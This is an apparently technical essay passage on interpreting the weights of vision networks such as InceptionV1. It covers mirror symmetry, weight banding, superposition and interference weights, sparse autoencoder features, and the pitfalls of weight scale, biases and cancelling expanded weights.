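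Other researchers had conjectured that two networks trained on the same task become nearly interchangeable once the neurons of one are put in the right order. If that is true of a network and its mirror image, then flipping all the filters has about the same effect as reordering the neurons. This is the rule for weights, with a flip in place of a rotation. A further assumption is that if the reordering puts neuron *a* in the place of *b*, it also puts *b* in the place of *a*.

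To test the conjecture, Bökman and Kahl flipped a trained network, reordered its neurons to match the original, and averaged the two sets of weights. If the layers are symmetric, averaging should change almost nothing. They ran this on VGG11, a convolutional network, with small photographs from the CIFAR10 dataset:

| Network | Accuracy | Relative loss of accuracy after averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without flipped images | 87.9% | 5.0% |
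| Trained with flipped images | 90.1% | 4.0% |
| Also penalized for answering differently after a flip | 89.2% | 0.2% |
| Symmetric by design | 89.9% | 0.1% |

For comparison, averaging two separately trained ordinary networks caused a 5.1% drop. The result for the penalized network strongly supports the link between symmetric answers and symmetric layers. The evidence for ordinary training is weaker, since a 4.0% drop is only a little better than 5.1%. However, part of the 4.0% may be matching error, because the method for matching neurons sometimes fails even on networks that are symmetric by design.

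The larger ResNet50, trained on ImageNet, fit the conjecture better. Averaging it with its mirror image lowered accuracy by 2.9 or 4.4 percentage points, depending on the training recipe, compared with a reported 20 points for two separate ResNet50s. Networks trained without labels did considerably worse than these, even though their training also encouraged them to ignore flips.

Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant*, prove that if a network as a whole is equivariant, its layers are too, provided the network is *identifiable*. This means that two sets of weights that compute the same function can differ only in trivial ways, such as the order of the neurons. The theorem also covers networks with inactive or duplicate neurons if what remains after removing them is identifiable.

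The proof is short enough to sketch for a network that gives the same output after a flip:

1. Flip the weights of the first layer and leave the others alone. The new network does to an image what the old one did to its mirror image, so it computes the same function.
2. By identifiability, the new weights must be the old ones with the hidden neurons reordered. Each first-layer neuron therefore has a mirrored twin or is its own mirror image.
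3. The second layer's weights haven't changed, so they must stay the same when its inputs and outputs are reordered together. That is the symmetry rule for the second layer, and the same reasoning continues through the network.

Whether this applies to a real network depends on its activation function. Identifiability is proven for the hyperbolic tangent, for a broad family of S-shaped functions and for sufficiently high powers, among others. For deep networks with ReLUs, including InceptionV1, it remains an open problem. One obstacle is that

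max(0, x) − max(0, −x) = x

so a pair of neurons can pass a signal on as though there were no ReLU. A network can mix signals among several such pairs and undo the mixing in the next layer, which changes the weights without changing the output. Shahverdi and colleagues saw signs of this in small networks trained on CIFAR10. With the hyperbolic tangent, the first-layer filters were mostly symmetric or had mirrored twins, some with reversed signs. With GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU that satisfies the same identity, many filters in a network trained to reproduce its input came with negated copies instead. The theorem also leaves out skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it and are common in modern networks.

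A more basic limit is that these results assume a symmetry of the whole network. ImageNet classification has one for left-right flips but not for arbitrary rotations, since most photographs are taken upright. The results could therefore explain the mirrored dog heads, but hardly the curve detectors at every angle. Those probably arise because small pieces of a photograph occur at many angles even when the whole photograph doesn't. This would also fit the change from rotated families in the early layers to mirrored pairs in the middle ones, where neurons respond to larger parts of the image.

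### Stripes in the last layers

In the final convolutional layer of InceptionV1, the weights of many neurons show the same horizontal stripes when drawn as small three-colour pictures. No earlier layer looks like this. Schubert found the stripes by accident and thought they were a bug. In *Weight Banding*, Petrov, Voss and colleagues (2021) also found them in ResNet50 and VGG19, but not in AlexNet.

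They suspected that global average pooling causes the horizontal stripes. This step replaces each channel's grid of activations with its average before the final classification, which discards position. If one channel detects sky and another grass, their averages are the same whether the sky is above the grass or below it. A neuron excited by sky in its top row and grass in its bottom row can preserve the difference, because it fires strongly only when the sky is above the grass, and its average reflects that. Horizontal stripes suit this purpose because they distinguish up from down and ignore left and right. AlexNet has no such pooling step, so its final layers can treat each position separately.

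To test the idea, Petrov and colleagues built a simple network that reliably produced stripes and changed one thing at a time:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Training images rotated by 90 degrees | Vertical stripes |
| Global average pooling removed | No stripes |
| Averaging across each row only, so that height survives | No clear stripes in the last layer, but clear ones in the layer before |

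The rotated images rule out a software fault that favours rows and show that the direction of the stripes comes from the photographs. Removing the pooling step shows that the architecture matters too. That change altered more than the treatment of position, because it also gave the final layer 49 times as many weights and made the network overfit, but the absence of stripes in AlexNet also suggests that the architecture matters.

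The result for row averaging surprised the researchers. If the stripes existed only to preserve vertical position through the final average, they should have disappeared completely once that average kept vertical position. The researchers' broader hypothesis is that the stripes preserve information lost in various pooling steps. The simple network has several earlier pooling steps, which may explain why stripes remained in the preceding layer, but the experiment doesn't show which step was responsible.

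They then retrained three standard networks, InceptionV1, ResNet50 and VGG19, with the same two main changes. Rotating the images rotated the stripes in all three. Removing global pooling eliminated the stripes in InceptionV1 and ResNet50, but not in VGG19. Global pooling is therefore a major cause of the stripes in some networks, but they can form without it in others.

When a weight map rotates with a neuron's preferred angle, the repetition supports an explanation of that particular neuron. The stripes explain little about what distinguishes one neuron from another, because nearly every neuron in the layer has them. Someone who looked at a single neuron in mixed5b might take its central band for part of an object's shape, unless they compared it with its neighbours and saw the same band there.

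## What if single neurons are the wrong units to read between?

The case studies so far mostly involve neurons with one clear meaning, but neuron 4e:55 has at least three, since it responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Its optimized images contain a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so Olah and colleagues reject the idea that it detects some subtle property shared by cats and cars. A positive weight from 4e:55 to a later neuron therefore leaves it unclear whether that neuron is supposed to be excited by cats or by cars.

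The problem is worse when both neurons have several meanings. If each has five, a single weight sets the connection strength for all 25 pairs of meanings. If the earlier neuron responds to both cat faces and car fronts, but only cat faces should excite the later one, another weight has to cancel the effect of car fronts. This could be a negative weight from a neuron that responds to cars but not cats. Someone who reads either weight on its own will misunderstand it.

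To deal with polysemantic neurons, Olah and colleagues suggested either "unfolding" a trained network into a larger one in which every unit has a single meaning, or training networks that never form such neurons. The fixes that researchers have tried on InceptionV1 are closer to unfolding.

### A car feature among dog detectors

Polysemantic neurons don't arise only because a network fails to tell things apart. In mixed4c, the network has a neuron that detects only cars, by responding to windows above wheels. In the next layer, however, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs.

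Olah and colleagues call this superposition, and think it lets the network use fewer neurons. A layer with *n* neurons can fit only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones it can fit grows exponentially with *n*. Later layers can still recover each feature from the shared neurons as long as cars and dogs don't appear together.

An invented example shows how the recovery works. Four neurons, D₁ to D₄, each respond to a different kind of dog with an activation of 1. A car adds 0.5 to all four. A later neuron has a weight of +1 from each of them and a bias of −1.5:

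| At this position | D₁ | D₂ | D₃ | D₄ | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dog of the first kind | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A car | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Both of these | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Dogs of the first and second kinds | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |

The later neuron detects cars, and four neurons have stored five features. Each kind of dog can still be recovered. For example, a neuron with a weight of +1 from D₁ and −⅓ from each of the others gets a sum of 1 from the first kind of dog and 0 from a car. Errors arise when features coincide. A dog beside the car triples the car neuron's output, and two kinds of dog in one place activate it with no car present. The arrangement is worthwhile only if such coincidences are rare.

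Someone who has looked at D₁ to D₄ and named all four after dogs can misread the later neuron, even though every weight is accurate and every name is nearly right. The later neuron has equal positive weights from all four, so this person would wrongly conclude that it detects dogs of any kind.

### The weight between two features

A feature that several neurons share corresponds to a direction in the layer's activation space. Let *u* be the direction of a feature in the earlier layer and *v* the direction of one in the later layer. The weight between them at offset *d* is

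F[d, u, v] = Σ_i Σ_j u_i · W[d, i, j] · v_j

or, in matrix terms, the output direction times the weight matrix times the input direction. If *u* and *v* each pick out a single neuron, this is the ordinary weight W[d, i, j]. The result is again one signed number per offset, so researchers can draw it as a map like any other. (It ignores the ReLU on the later neurons, since it combines their pre-activations.)

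In the dog example, the car feature has the direction (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), so its weight to the later neuron is 4 × 0.5 × 1 = 2. This weight fits the neuron's role as a car detector. But the formula also gives each kind of dog a weight of 1, which doesn't help detect cars, so the bias has to suppress the neuron's response to dogs.

Would better-chosen weights remove these unwanted connections? Often they can't. Take two layers of two neurons each, and let activations be negative to keep the geometry simple. The first layer stores the features *wheels*, *fur* and *leaves*, and the second stores *cars*, *dogs* and *trees*. In each layer the three features point 120 degrees apart:

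(1, 0), (−½, √3/2), (−½, −√3/2)

The network needs three connections, from wheels to cars, fur to dogs and leaves to trees. Suppose each neuron has a weight of 1 to its counterpart in the next layer and 0 to the other. The weight from fur to cars is then 1 × (−½) + 0 × (√3/2) = −½, and the full set is:

| | To cars | To dogs | To trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| From wheels | 1 | −½ | −½ |
| From fur | −½ | 1 | −½ |
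| From leaves | −½ | −½ | 1 |

The network needs only the three weights of 1, but no choice of W makes all the other weights zero. The three input directions add up to (0, 0), so the three weights into any later feature must also add up to zero. If wheels excite cars with a weight of 1, the weights from fur and leaves to cars must add up to −1.

When fur appears alone, the −½ does no harm, because a ReLU on the car feature would remove it. When fur and wheels appear together, cars and dogs each receive ½ instead of 1. Unwanted weights can also be excitatory. If the only non-zero weight ran from the first neuron to its counterpart, fur would excite trees with a weight of (−½) × (−½) = +¼.

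The negative weight exists only because three features share two neurons. A reader with only the table might well conclude, wrongly, that fur counts as evidence against cars. That explanation is plausible, and it has the same form as the real inhibition between curve detectors of opposite orientations.

### How interference can pass for mechanism

*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls these unwanted connections interference weights and considers two definitions. The first defines interference as the difference between the observed weights and the ideal weights a network would learn if it had enough neurons to give each feature its own. Under the second, a weight is interference if removing it alone lowers the loss, the quantity that training minimizes, or leaves it unchanged.

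Both definitions classify the −½s in the table as interference, but they can give different results for other weights. If a useful weight is 0.8 and its ideal value is 1, the missing 0.2 counts as interference under the first definition, while the whole weight counts as real under the second.

Olah and colleagues trained small artificial networks in which they knew what each weight was for. They trained one of them twice, from different random starting points, to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then recover them. Each feature was present 2% of the time. The useful weights were clearly positive in both runs, while the interference weights in one run were unrelated to those in the other. Comparing separately trained networks could therefore help expose interference.

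A second network stored 128 features in 16 dimensions and had a harder task, with connections between different features. Its real and interference weights overlapped in size, so discarding small weights wouldn't separate the two.

In a third experiment, two sets of features never occurred together. The weights between the sets varied more than those within a set, and some were very large and negative, probably because such a weight does no harm if the later feature is already inactive whenever the earlier one fires. This makes weights in vision networks harder to interpret, because a useful mechanism for telling apart things that never coincide would also involve inhibition between them. A strong negative weight from fur to cars could help the network distinguish the two, or it could be there only because it does no harm.

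The note carries a warning that it is very preliminary and that readers should have low confidence in its claims. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) provide firmer evidence in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, which studies a one-layer network with about 2.9 million parameters, trained on real text. They multiplied out the connections between its input tokens (words or pieces of words), its internal features and its output tokens, which gave around 331 million weights. They then measured how the loss changed when they removed individual weights.

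The largest direct weight from the token "IN" to an output favours "utions", a continuation that never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this weight affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse. A mislabeled feature can't explain the odd connection, because the token's meaning is not in doubt. Large weights aren't always misleading, though. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights favour pieces of Chinese characters and improve the predictions.

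Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size across the model. Ranking weights by their measured effect on the output worked much better than ranking them by size. Turner and colleagues could remove the 70% with the least effect and raise the loss by only about 0.01 (the training loss was around 3.3), but far too many weights remained to read. In a random sample, nearly half the weights helped at least slightly on average, which suggests that removing interference won't be enough to produce a simple circuit. They suspect that the remaining density comes from describing the model in terms of the wrong features.

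These percentages may not hold for a vision network, but the mechanism applies to InceptionV1, including its neurons that aren't polysemantic. The bottleneck in the 5x5 branch of mixed3b squeezes the expanded weights much as the toy networks do. Some expanded weights into the curve detectors could therefore be interference even if every neuron at both ends had a single clear meaning. The many small, unexplained weights are obvious candidates.

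The large weights are safer to interpret. Nothing evident would make interference follow a curve and rotate with the detector's orientation, and the high- and low-frequency factors also appear in AlexNet, which has no bottleneck. But structure alone doesn't rule out interference. When Olah and colleagues trained their first toy network for longer, its interference weights also became more structured.

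Interference weights affect what a network computes, and one hypothesis is that they help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that fool the network. A researcher can try to ignore these weights when studying what the network learned, but needs to account for them when predicting how it will respond to an unusual image.

### Sparse autoencoders on the early layers

To use the formula for F, researchers first need the directions *u* and *v*. A sparse autoencoder looks for them by approximating each list of activations **x** as

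**x** ≈ **b** + Σ_i f_i(**x**) · **d**_i

where **d**_i is the direction of feature *i* and f_i(**x**) is how strongly the feature is active. Training rewards a good approximation and penalizes activity, so only a few features should be active at once.

Gorton's *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* trains such networks on the five layers from conv2d0 to mixed3b, with two to eight times as many features as neurons. The training data came from ten positions in each ImageNet photograph. Positions with strong activations were more likely to be chosen, because most positions show background and produce little activity. To save computation, Gorton used only the 3x3 branch of mixed3a and only the 5x5 branch of mixed3b.

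Besides the extra curve features that fill gaps in the neuron family, the autoencoders found features that split up neurons people had struggled to name. For instance, earlier researchers could not categorize neuron 44 in conv2d1, which the autoencoder splits into detectors of brightness gradients, colour contrasts and complex Gabor patterns. Neuron 376 in mixed3b, which detects boundaries and responds more strongly when one side is fur, splits into a general boundary detector and one specifically for fur, both at the same orientation.

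Gorton checked what a feature responds to by sampling photographs from ten levels of activation. But the paper presents a handful of examples, and Gorton notes that it doesn't systematically establish how typical they are.

All of this evidence comes from activations. The study finds new curve features but doesn't show how the network builds them, because it doesn't multiply the features' directions by InceptionV1's weights. The group crosscoders that Gorton used to find families in mixed3b also work from activations.

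Reading the weights would be a natural next step, but an autoencoder has two sets of weights to choose from. The encoder computes how active a feature is, and the decoder holds the directions **d**_i. For the later feature, *v* should come from the encoder, because the encoder determines what makes the feature active. For the earlier feature, *u* should come from the decoder, because that is the pattern the feature contributes to the layer. If a feature's encoder and decoder weights differ a lot, using the wrong one could produce a misleading map.

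The formula is linear, so the map into a feature is a weighted sum of the maps into its neurons. For a curve feature that fills a gap, one could check whether this sum forms a clean band of excitation along the missing curve. A patchy result would suggest that the autoencoder had found a convenient summary of the activations rather than something the network builds as a unit.

### Features that cross branches

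Gorton had expected each feature to stay within one branch of a module, and so trained on each branch separately. This expectation was based partly on "branch specialization", meaning that neurons in the same branch tend to detect related things. In mixed3b, for example, earlier work had found the curve detectors concentrated in the 5x5 branch.

A later autoencoder for all of mixed3b showed that superposition across branches was much more common than Gorton had thought. Even the most specialized feature had only about 80% of its positive weight on the 5x5 branch. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated features, which helps explain why reading them neuron by neuron worked so well. Many other features seem to be spread over several branches.

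This makes it harder to read how a feature is built. The incoming weights of a feature spread over all four branches combine a 1x1 map, a 3x3 map, a 5x5 map and the weights of the pooling branch, rather than forming a single window. One can add the first three at their shared positions, but the sum can't include the pooling branch because its first step isn't linear.

Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, extended the search to the five layers from mixed4a to mixed4e. He trained an autoencoder on each whole layer, with sixteen times as many features as neurons. These autoencoders keep the 32 most active features and set the rest to zero, instead of penalizing activity. They also use the same weights for the encoder and the decoder. Bozoukov chose this design to limit dead features, which almost never become active and can make up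 most of an ordinary autoencoder's features. Sharing the weights also removes the choice between encoder and decoder directions.

He found that different branches specialise in different things. The 5x5 branch seems to deal with complex shapes in mixed4a, animals in particular poses or positions in mixed4b, and particular species in mixed4d and mixed4e. The features concentrated in the 1x1 branch of mixed4d mostly concern colour.

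How strong the specialization is depends on which norm is used to measure it. Bozoukov calls a feature in mixed4c specialized because about 40% of its norm lies on the 5x5 branch. In the design by Szegedy and colleagues, that branch supplies 64 of the layer's 512 channels. A feature spread evenly over the layer would have 12.5% of its summed absolute weights there, but √(64/512), or about 35%, of its L2 norm. Bozoukov doesn't specify the norm, so 40% could be a strong concentration or hardly any. In mixed4d, animal-part features have shares between 40% and 60%, which is somewhat clearer evidence of specialization.

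Bozoukov also describes a circuit through three layers. Features for animals facing left and right in mixed4b feed an animal-face feature in mixed4c, which feeds features for fluffy white dogs and dogs' legs in mixed4d. The first step resembles the way InceptionV1 combines left- and right-facing dog heads.

Bozoukov may not have read this circuit from weights. His paper quotes the formula for the weight between two directions, but it also describes a second method, which removes an activation vector associated with a feature, finds the vector in the next layer that changes most, and matches it to a feature by the similarity of their directions. He doesn't say which method produced the circuit, and he doesn't give the signs or spatial maps of its links. If he used the second method, the circuit shows that one feature influences another on certain images, but not where in the window it does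 so or whether the influence is direct.

He also suggests that some features are spread across layers as well as neurons. Mixed4b and mixed4c contain similar features, and two-dimensional projections of their directions form similar rings, so he proposes that the network copies features from one layer to the next. The evidence is thin. Both layers can have features for animals facing left because the later layer refines the earlier one, and projecting hundreds of dimensions onto two can make different arrangements look similar. The weights could help test whether a feature is simply copied. If it is, there should be a strong positive weight from the earlier feature to its counterpart at the centre of the window, and little contribution from anything else.

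### One curve feature or many?

Sparse autoencoders replace neurons with directions, but they still assume that each feature is a single direction. Fel and colleagues think this assumption is wrong for curves, because orientation varies continuously around a circle. Ten neurons divide that circle into ten coarse slices, and an autoencoder divides it into finer ones. On their view, both split up one feature, and the number of curve features an autoencoder finds reflects the autoencoder rather than InceptionV1.

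Training a sparse autoencoder penalizes active directions. Two perpendicular directions are enough to describe any point on a flat circle exactly, but most points need both at once. Giving each slice of the circle its own direction and activating only the nearest one reduces the penalty. With *m* evenly spaced directions, the nearest is never more than 180°/*m* away, and the largest error is sin(180°/*m*) of the circle's radius, or about 31% for ten directions and 8% for forty. A larger dictionary will therefore tend to cut the circle into more pieces, regardless of how the network uses the circle.

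Their alternative, the block-sparse featurizer, groups directions into blocks and penalizes each active block, regardless of how many of its directions are in use. In the version they applied to the curves, the directions within a block are at right angles to each other, and only the blocks with the largest norms stay active. A block's norm shows how strongly its feature is present, and the position within the block shows which variant it is, such as the curve's orientation.

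Fel and colleagues first tested the idea on artificial data made by adding together points from circles, spheres and other known shapes. Blocks recovered 93% to 97% of the variance of each shape's contribution, compared with about 53% for an ordinary sparse autoencoder. The data followed the method's assumptions, so this test shows that the method works when those assumptions hold.

In InceptionV1, a single block of sixteen directions stayed active for drawn curves at every orientation. The first three harmonics accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variation within it. Because harmonic analysis can describe any signal, including noise, Fel and colleagues checked the higher harmonics by keeping the first harmonic of the block's input, replacing everything else with random noise of equal strength, and passing the result through the same block. The second and third harmonics then accounted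 for only 0.04% each. Their shares were larger in the network's raw responses to curves (26% and 17%) than in the block, so they weren't a by-product of the featurizer.

This is good evidence that the curve activations form one continuous structure more complex than a circle, but the evidence comes entirely from activations. When Fel and colleagues write that the curve neurons "read from" this structure, they are describing how the neurons' responses relate to it, not weights that connect them to it.

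The connection between two blocks at each offset is a matrix instead of a number. If early and late curves each used only the first harmonic, a 2×2 matrix would be enough, and its four entries would replace the hundred weights between ten early and ten late detectors. Three harmonics would need a 6×6 matrix with 36 entries. Such a matrix has no overall sign, so we could call the connection excitatory or inhibitory only after choosing an orientation at each end.

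The fragmentation objection seems stronger against autoencoder features than against neurons. How an autoencoder divides the curve structure depends on its size and training penalty, but the ten curve neurons are part of InceptionV1. Each has its own incoming weights and bias, and the ReLU acts on each one separately, so an explanation of how the layer produces the curve structure has to include them. Blocks may be better units for describing what the next layer does with that structure. To test this, one could multiply the block's directions by the weights into mixed4a and see whether the neurons there use the same few harmonics or particular curve neurons.

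## When do weights misstate what drives a neuron?

A neuron's incoming weights could give a wrong impression of what drives it even if every unit in the network had one meaning and the right name. Its behaviour also depends on how strongly and how often each input fires, which inputs fire together, and where the ReLUs set negative values to zero, and weight maps show none of these.

### The scale of a weight is arbitrary

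For any positive number *c*, max(0, c·x) = c·max(0, x). *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) uses this to show that you can multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by *c* and divide its outgoing weights by *c* without changing the function the network computes. In a convolutional network, the same factor applies at every position in a channel.

Setting *c* to 10 for channel L of the bar detector makes L fire at 10 where it used to fire at 1, and shrinks its weights to the bar detector from ±1 to ±0.1. A bright bar still gives 3 × 10 × 0.1 = 3 from L, and every output stays the same. But the norm of L's map falls from about 2.4 to 0.24, while R's is still 2.4. Anyone ranking the inputs by norm would conclude that the neuron relies mainly on R, and a diagram of the top fifty inputs might leave L out.

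The remedy is to multiply each weight by its input's typical activation σ_i, for example the standard deviation over many images:

W̃[d, i, j] = σ_i · W[d, i, j]

Rescaling neuron i by a factor c multiplies the standard deviation of its activation, σ_i, by c and divides its outgoing weight W by c, so their product stays the same. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) proves a squared version of this for a neuron's outgoing weights, showing that rescaling doesn't change the variance of the neuron's activation times the squared norm of those weights. Variance alone is not enough to rank neurons, because rescaling each neuron separately can put their variances in any order.

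Some trained networks do have such uneven scales. In *Data-Free Quantization Through Weight Equalization and Bias Correction*, Nagel, van Baalen and colleagues (2019) found that weight ranges differ strongly between the channels of an early layer in MobileNetV2, an image classifier designed for phones. This matters when engineers store weights as 8-bit integers. If one channel's weights run from −128 to 128 and another's from −0.5 to 0.5, rounding both on the same grid turns the second channel into zeros. In an earlier test that they cite, such rounding cut the network's ImageNet accuracy from 70.9% to 0.1%. Nagel and colleagues rescaled the channels to have similar ranges, which does not change the network's output before rounding. With a further correction for rounding errors, they got close to the original accuracy.

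A penalty on squared weights, which is common in training, favours one scale for each neuron. Suppose a neuron's incoming weights and bias have squared norm A and its outgoing weights have squared norm B. Multiplying the incoming weights and bias by c and dividing the outgoing weights by c makes the total c²A + B/c², which is smallest when the two terms are equal. Equalising these terms doesn't make different channels fire equally strongly, so the weights still need correcting for each channel's typical activation.

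Pruning a network by weight size can reduce its accuracy more if its neurons have been rescaled. *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (2024) compares two ways to choose which weights to remove from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. One removes the smallest weights. The other scores each weight by multiplying the absolute weights along every path that uses it, then adding up the products. Rescaling a neuron multiplies its incoming weights by *c* and its outgoing weights by 1/*c*, so the two factors cancel along each path and the score stays the same. After retraining, the two methods gave the same accuracy at every level tried between 10% and 80% of weights removed. Randomly rescaling the trained network's neurons before pruning didn't change the function it computed, but pruning by size then removed different weights and accuracy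 dropped sharply.

Rescaling can't flip a sign or change the shape of a map, because *c* is positive and the same at every offset. In the work on InceptionV1, the band of excitation along a curve and the opposite signs of the two frequency factors would therefore still hold. The scale of the bottleneck in between doesn't affect expanded weights either, because *c* cancels in the product.

Rescaling a neuron can change its ranking by weight without changing what the network does. For example, scaling a mixed3b neuron up by ten would move it up Schubert and colleagues' list of the neurons with the strongest weights from the high-low frequency detectors. Dividing by the norm of all the neuron's incoming weights would fix this. Scale also affects memberships in the frequency factors. A conv2d2 neuron that fires strongly can have the same influence with smaller weights, so its membership understates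 its influence.

### A large weight that seldom matters

Multiplying by typical activation mixes together how strongly an input fires and how often, and the right mixture depends on what you want to know. Consider two inputs that both have an activation of 1 when they fire:

| | Weight | Fires at | Average contribution | Standard deviation of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 5 | 0.1% of positions | 0.005 | 0.16 |
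| Input B | 0.5 | 20% of positions | 0.1 | 0.2 |

On average, B contributes twenty times as much as A. The standard deviations of their contributions are nearly equal, and at the positions where A fires, A contributes ten times as much as B. All three comparisons are correct. A feature specific to one ImageNet label should appear in roughly one photograph in a thousand, but it could be the neuron's most important input for those photographs. I would therefore be wary of replacing the weight with any single average. It is better to report the raw weight together with how often the input fires.

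Inputs that fire together are a different problem. Say a neuron has a weight of +3 from a snout detector and −3 from an ear detector, and that each detector's activation has a standard deviation of 1. If ρ is the correlation between the two, the variance of their joint contribution is

9 + 9 − 18ρ = 18(1 − ρ)

If snouts and ears were independent, the standard deviation of their combined contribution would be about 4.2. With a correlation of 0.95, it is about 0.95. If their activations were always identical, the two inputs would cancel out, even though their weights might be the two largest in the diagram. They would matter only for an image that broke the pattern, such as a snout with the ears hidden. Correcting each weight by its own input's activation doesn't reveal this cancellation, because the correction is applied to each input separately.

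A large contribution to a neuron's pre-activation can have no effect on its output. The pre-activation of 3b:379 averages about −200, so on a typical image the neuron is already silent, and an inhibitory input that subtracts another 50 leaves the output unchanged. Measuring the effect of inhibition on the output therefore requires counting it only where the neuron would otherwise have fired.

The most direct comparison of weights with realized influence comes from language models. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain et al., 2025) studies transcoders, sparse networks trained to imitate a layer's input-output map. One transcoder feature's influence on a later one is the earlier feature's activation, which depends on the text, times a fixed weight. Many of the strong weights matched connections that were active on relevant text, but some did so only in certain contexts. The method therefore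 treats a weight as meaningful only if it is an outlier, and then runs the model to check that the words the weight points to activate the feature.

Ameisen and colleagues averaged the influence between features over a dataset and got values that often differed substantially from the raw weights. This could mean that the raw weights are misleading, or that the averages are, because they change with the choice of dataset. For a vision network, I think both are partly true. Averages over ImageNet describe well what drives a neuron on ImageNet, but they are a poor guide to what it would do with X-rays.

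### When do the small weights win?

A neuron with a 5x5 window over 256 channels has 6,400 incoming weights. Suppose twenty are large, with size *w*, and all push the same way, while the other 6,380 are small, with size *s*. If every input has an activation of 1, how big must *s* be for the small weights together to contribute as much as the large ones?

| Small weights | Their total | They match the large ones when s/w reaches |
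|---|---|---|
| All push the same way | 6,380·s | 20 / 6,380 ≈ 0.3% |
| Have random signs | typically √6,380·s ≈ 80·s | 20 / 80 = 25% |

The gap between the rows is very large. A reader can ignore weights of a few percent without much harm if their signs are random, but if the signs agree, weights too faint to see on a map can together outweigh everything in the diagram.

With *w* = 1 and *s* = 0.02, the twenty large weights make up 89% of the squared norm but only 14% of the summed absolute weights. If the signs are random, the small weights add or subtract about 1.6, compared with 20 from the large ones. This matters little unless the neuron is near its threshold. If the large inputs exceed the threshold by 2, small inputs whose total varies by 1.6 around zero from image to image will silence the neuron roughly one time in ten.

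Small weights can also add up when their signs are mixed. Suppose they average −0.005 instead of zero, a difference too small to notice on a map. On an image busy enough to activate every input, they would subtract 6,380 × 0.005 ≈ 32, more than the large weights can add. The neuron would then respond to its preferred shape on a plain background but not in clutter. Real activations are sparser than this, so the effect would be smaller, but the average of the small weights is still worth computing. A diagram of the top inputs to 3b:379 doesn't show whether the neuron's average of −200 comes from the bias, a few strong inhibitory inputs, or thousands of weak ones.

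Nobody has a good explanation of what the small weights in InceptionV1 do. Voss and colleagues suspect that they could matter in important and subtle ways, because polysemantic neurons hint at this. Some may be interference weights, and others may help with colour and texture, which the hand-written curve detectors handled less well. The ResNet-18 results don't show that most weights can be ignored when reading a neuron's implementation, because after removing weights, the researchers reset the remaining ones to their values from early in training and trained them again. The network could therefore have found another way to do what the removed weights had done.

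Some of the small weights in the tail may contribute as much as the large ones, because their inputs fire more strongly. An input that fires at 50 needs a weight of only 0.02 to contribute as much as an input that fires at 1 with a weight of 1. Sorting by σ_i·W before separating large from small would be an easy first step.

### The same weights can mean AND or OR

Give a neuron two inputs that are either 0 or 1, each with a weight of 1. Its behaviour depends on the bias:

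| Bias | Neither input | One input | Both inputs | Behaves like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | a sum |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | OR |
| −1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | AND |

With more inputs, a bias of −(k − ½) makes the neuron fire when at least *k* of them do. The bar detector, with its bias of −4, needs at least five of its six pieces of edge. With a bias of −2.5, a complete left or right edge is enough by itself, since 3 − 2.5 = 0.5. The maps from L and R are the same at both biases, even though the neuron detects bars at −4 and either side of a bar at −2.5.

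The logic also depends on the strength of the inputs. If the image's contrast doubles so that L fires at 2, a lone left edge gives the original bar detector an output of 6 − 4 = 2, the same as a complete bar at ordinary contrast. So "AND" is a fair description only over some range of activations, and whether it applies depends on the range the inputs usually occupy.

A threshold can also let a neuron detect one feature from ambiguous inputs, as it did for the car detector that read from four dog neurons. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) describes one neuron that responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and another that responds to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. Only a car wheel activates both, so an AND of the two detects wheels, unless something like a cat's ear activates one neuron strongly enough that its input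 alone passes the threshold.

Can we just read the bias along with the weights, then? Not quite, because a bias is only meaningful relative to what the inputs do by default. Suppose one input never drops below 5. With a weight of 1 and a bias of −6.5, the neuron really has a threshold of 1.5, and the rest of the bias only offsets the input's constant part. Nagel and colleagues exploit this to shrink large biases. Where a channel's pre-activation is nearly always above some constant, they subtract that constant from the channel's bias and add its effect to the biases of the next layer. With their choice of constant, and if pre-activations follow a normal distribution, the result is exact for 99.865% of values. Two networks that behave the same on nearly every image can thus have quite different biases. A more useful number than the raw bias is the average pre-activation,

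b_j + Σ_i Σ_d W[d, i, j] · E[a_i]

where E[a_i] is the average activation of input *i*. It measures how far the neuron usually is from firing, and hence how much evidence it needs.

### Expanded weights that cancel

All of this concerns adjacent layers, where a neuron's pre-activation is exactly a weighted sum of its inputs. Expanded weights ignore the ReLUs in between and can fail much more completely. Let two neurons compare L and R in opposite directions, and let a third add them up:

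h₁ = max(0, L − R)

h₂ = max(0, R − L)

y = h₁ + h₂ = |L − R|

The expanded weight from L to y is 1 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = 0, and the weight from R is zero too. Yet y depends on nothing else:

| L | R | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Weights cancel in this way wherever a network separates two opposite cases and then accepts either, which is how it comes to respond regardless of polarity. In InceptionV1, for example, if a complex Gabor neuron in conv2d1 weights both filters of an opposite pair equally, its expanded weights to the pixels are exactly zero, so one of the best understood edge detectors in the network appears not to respond to the image.

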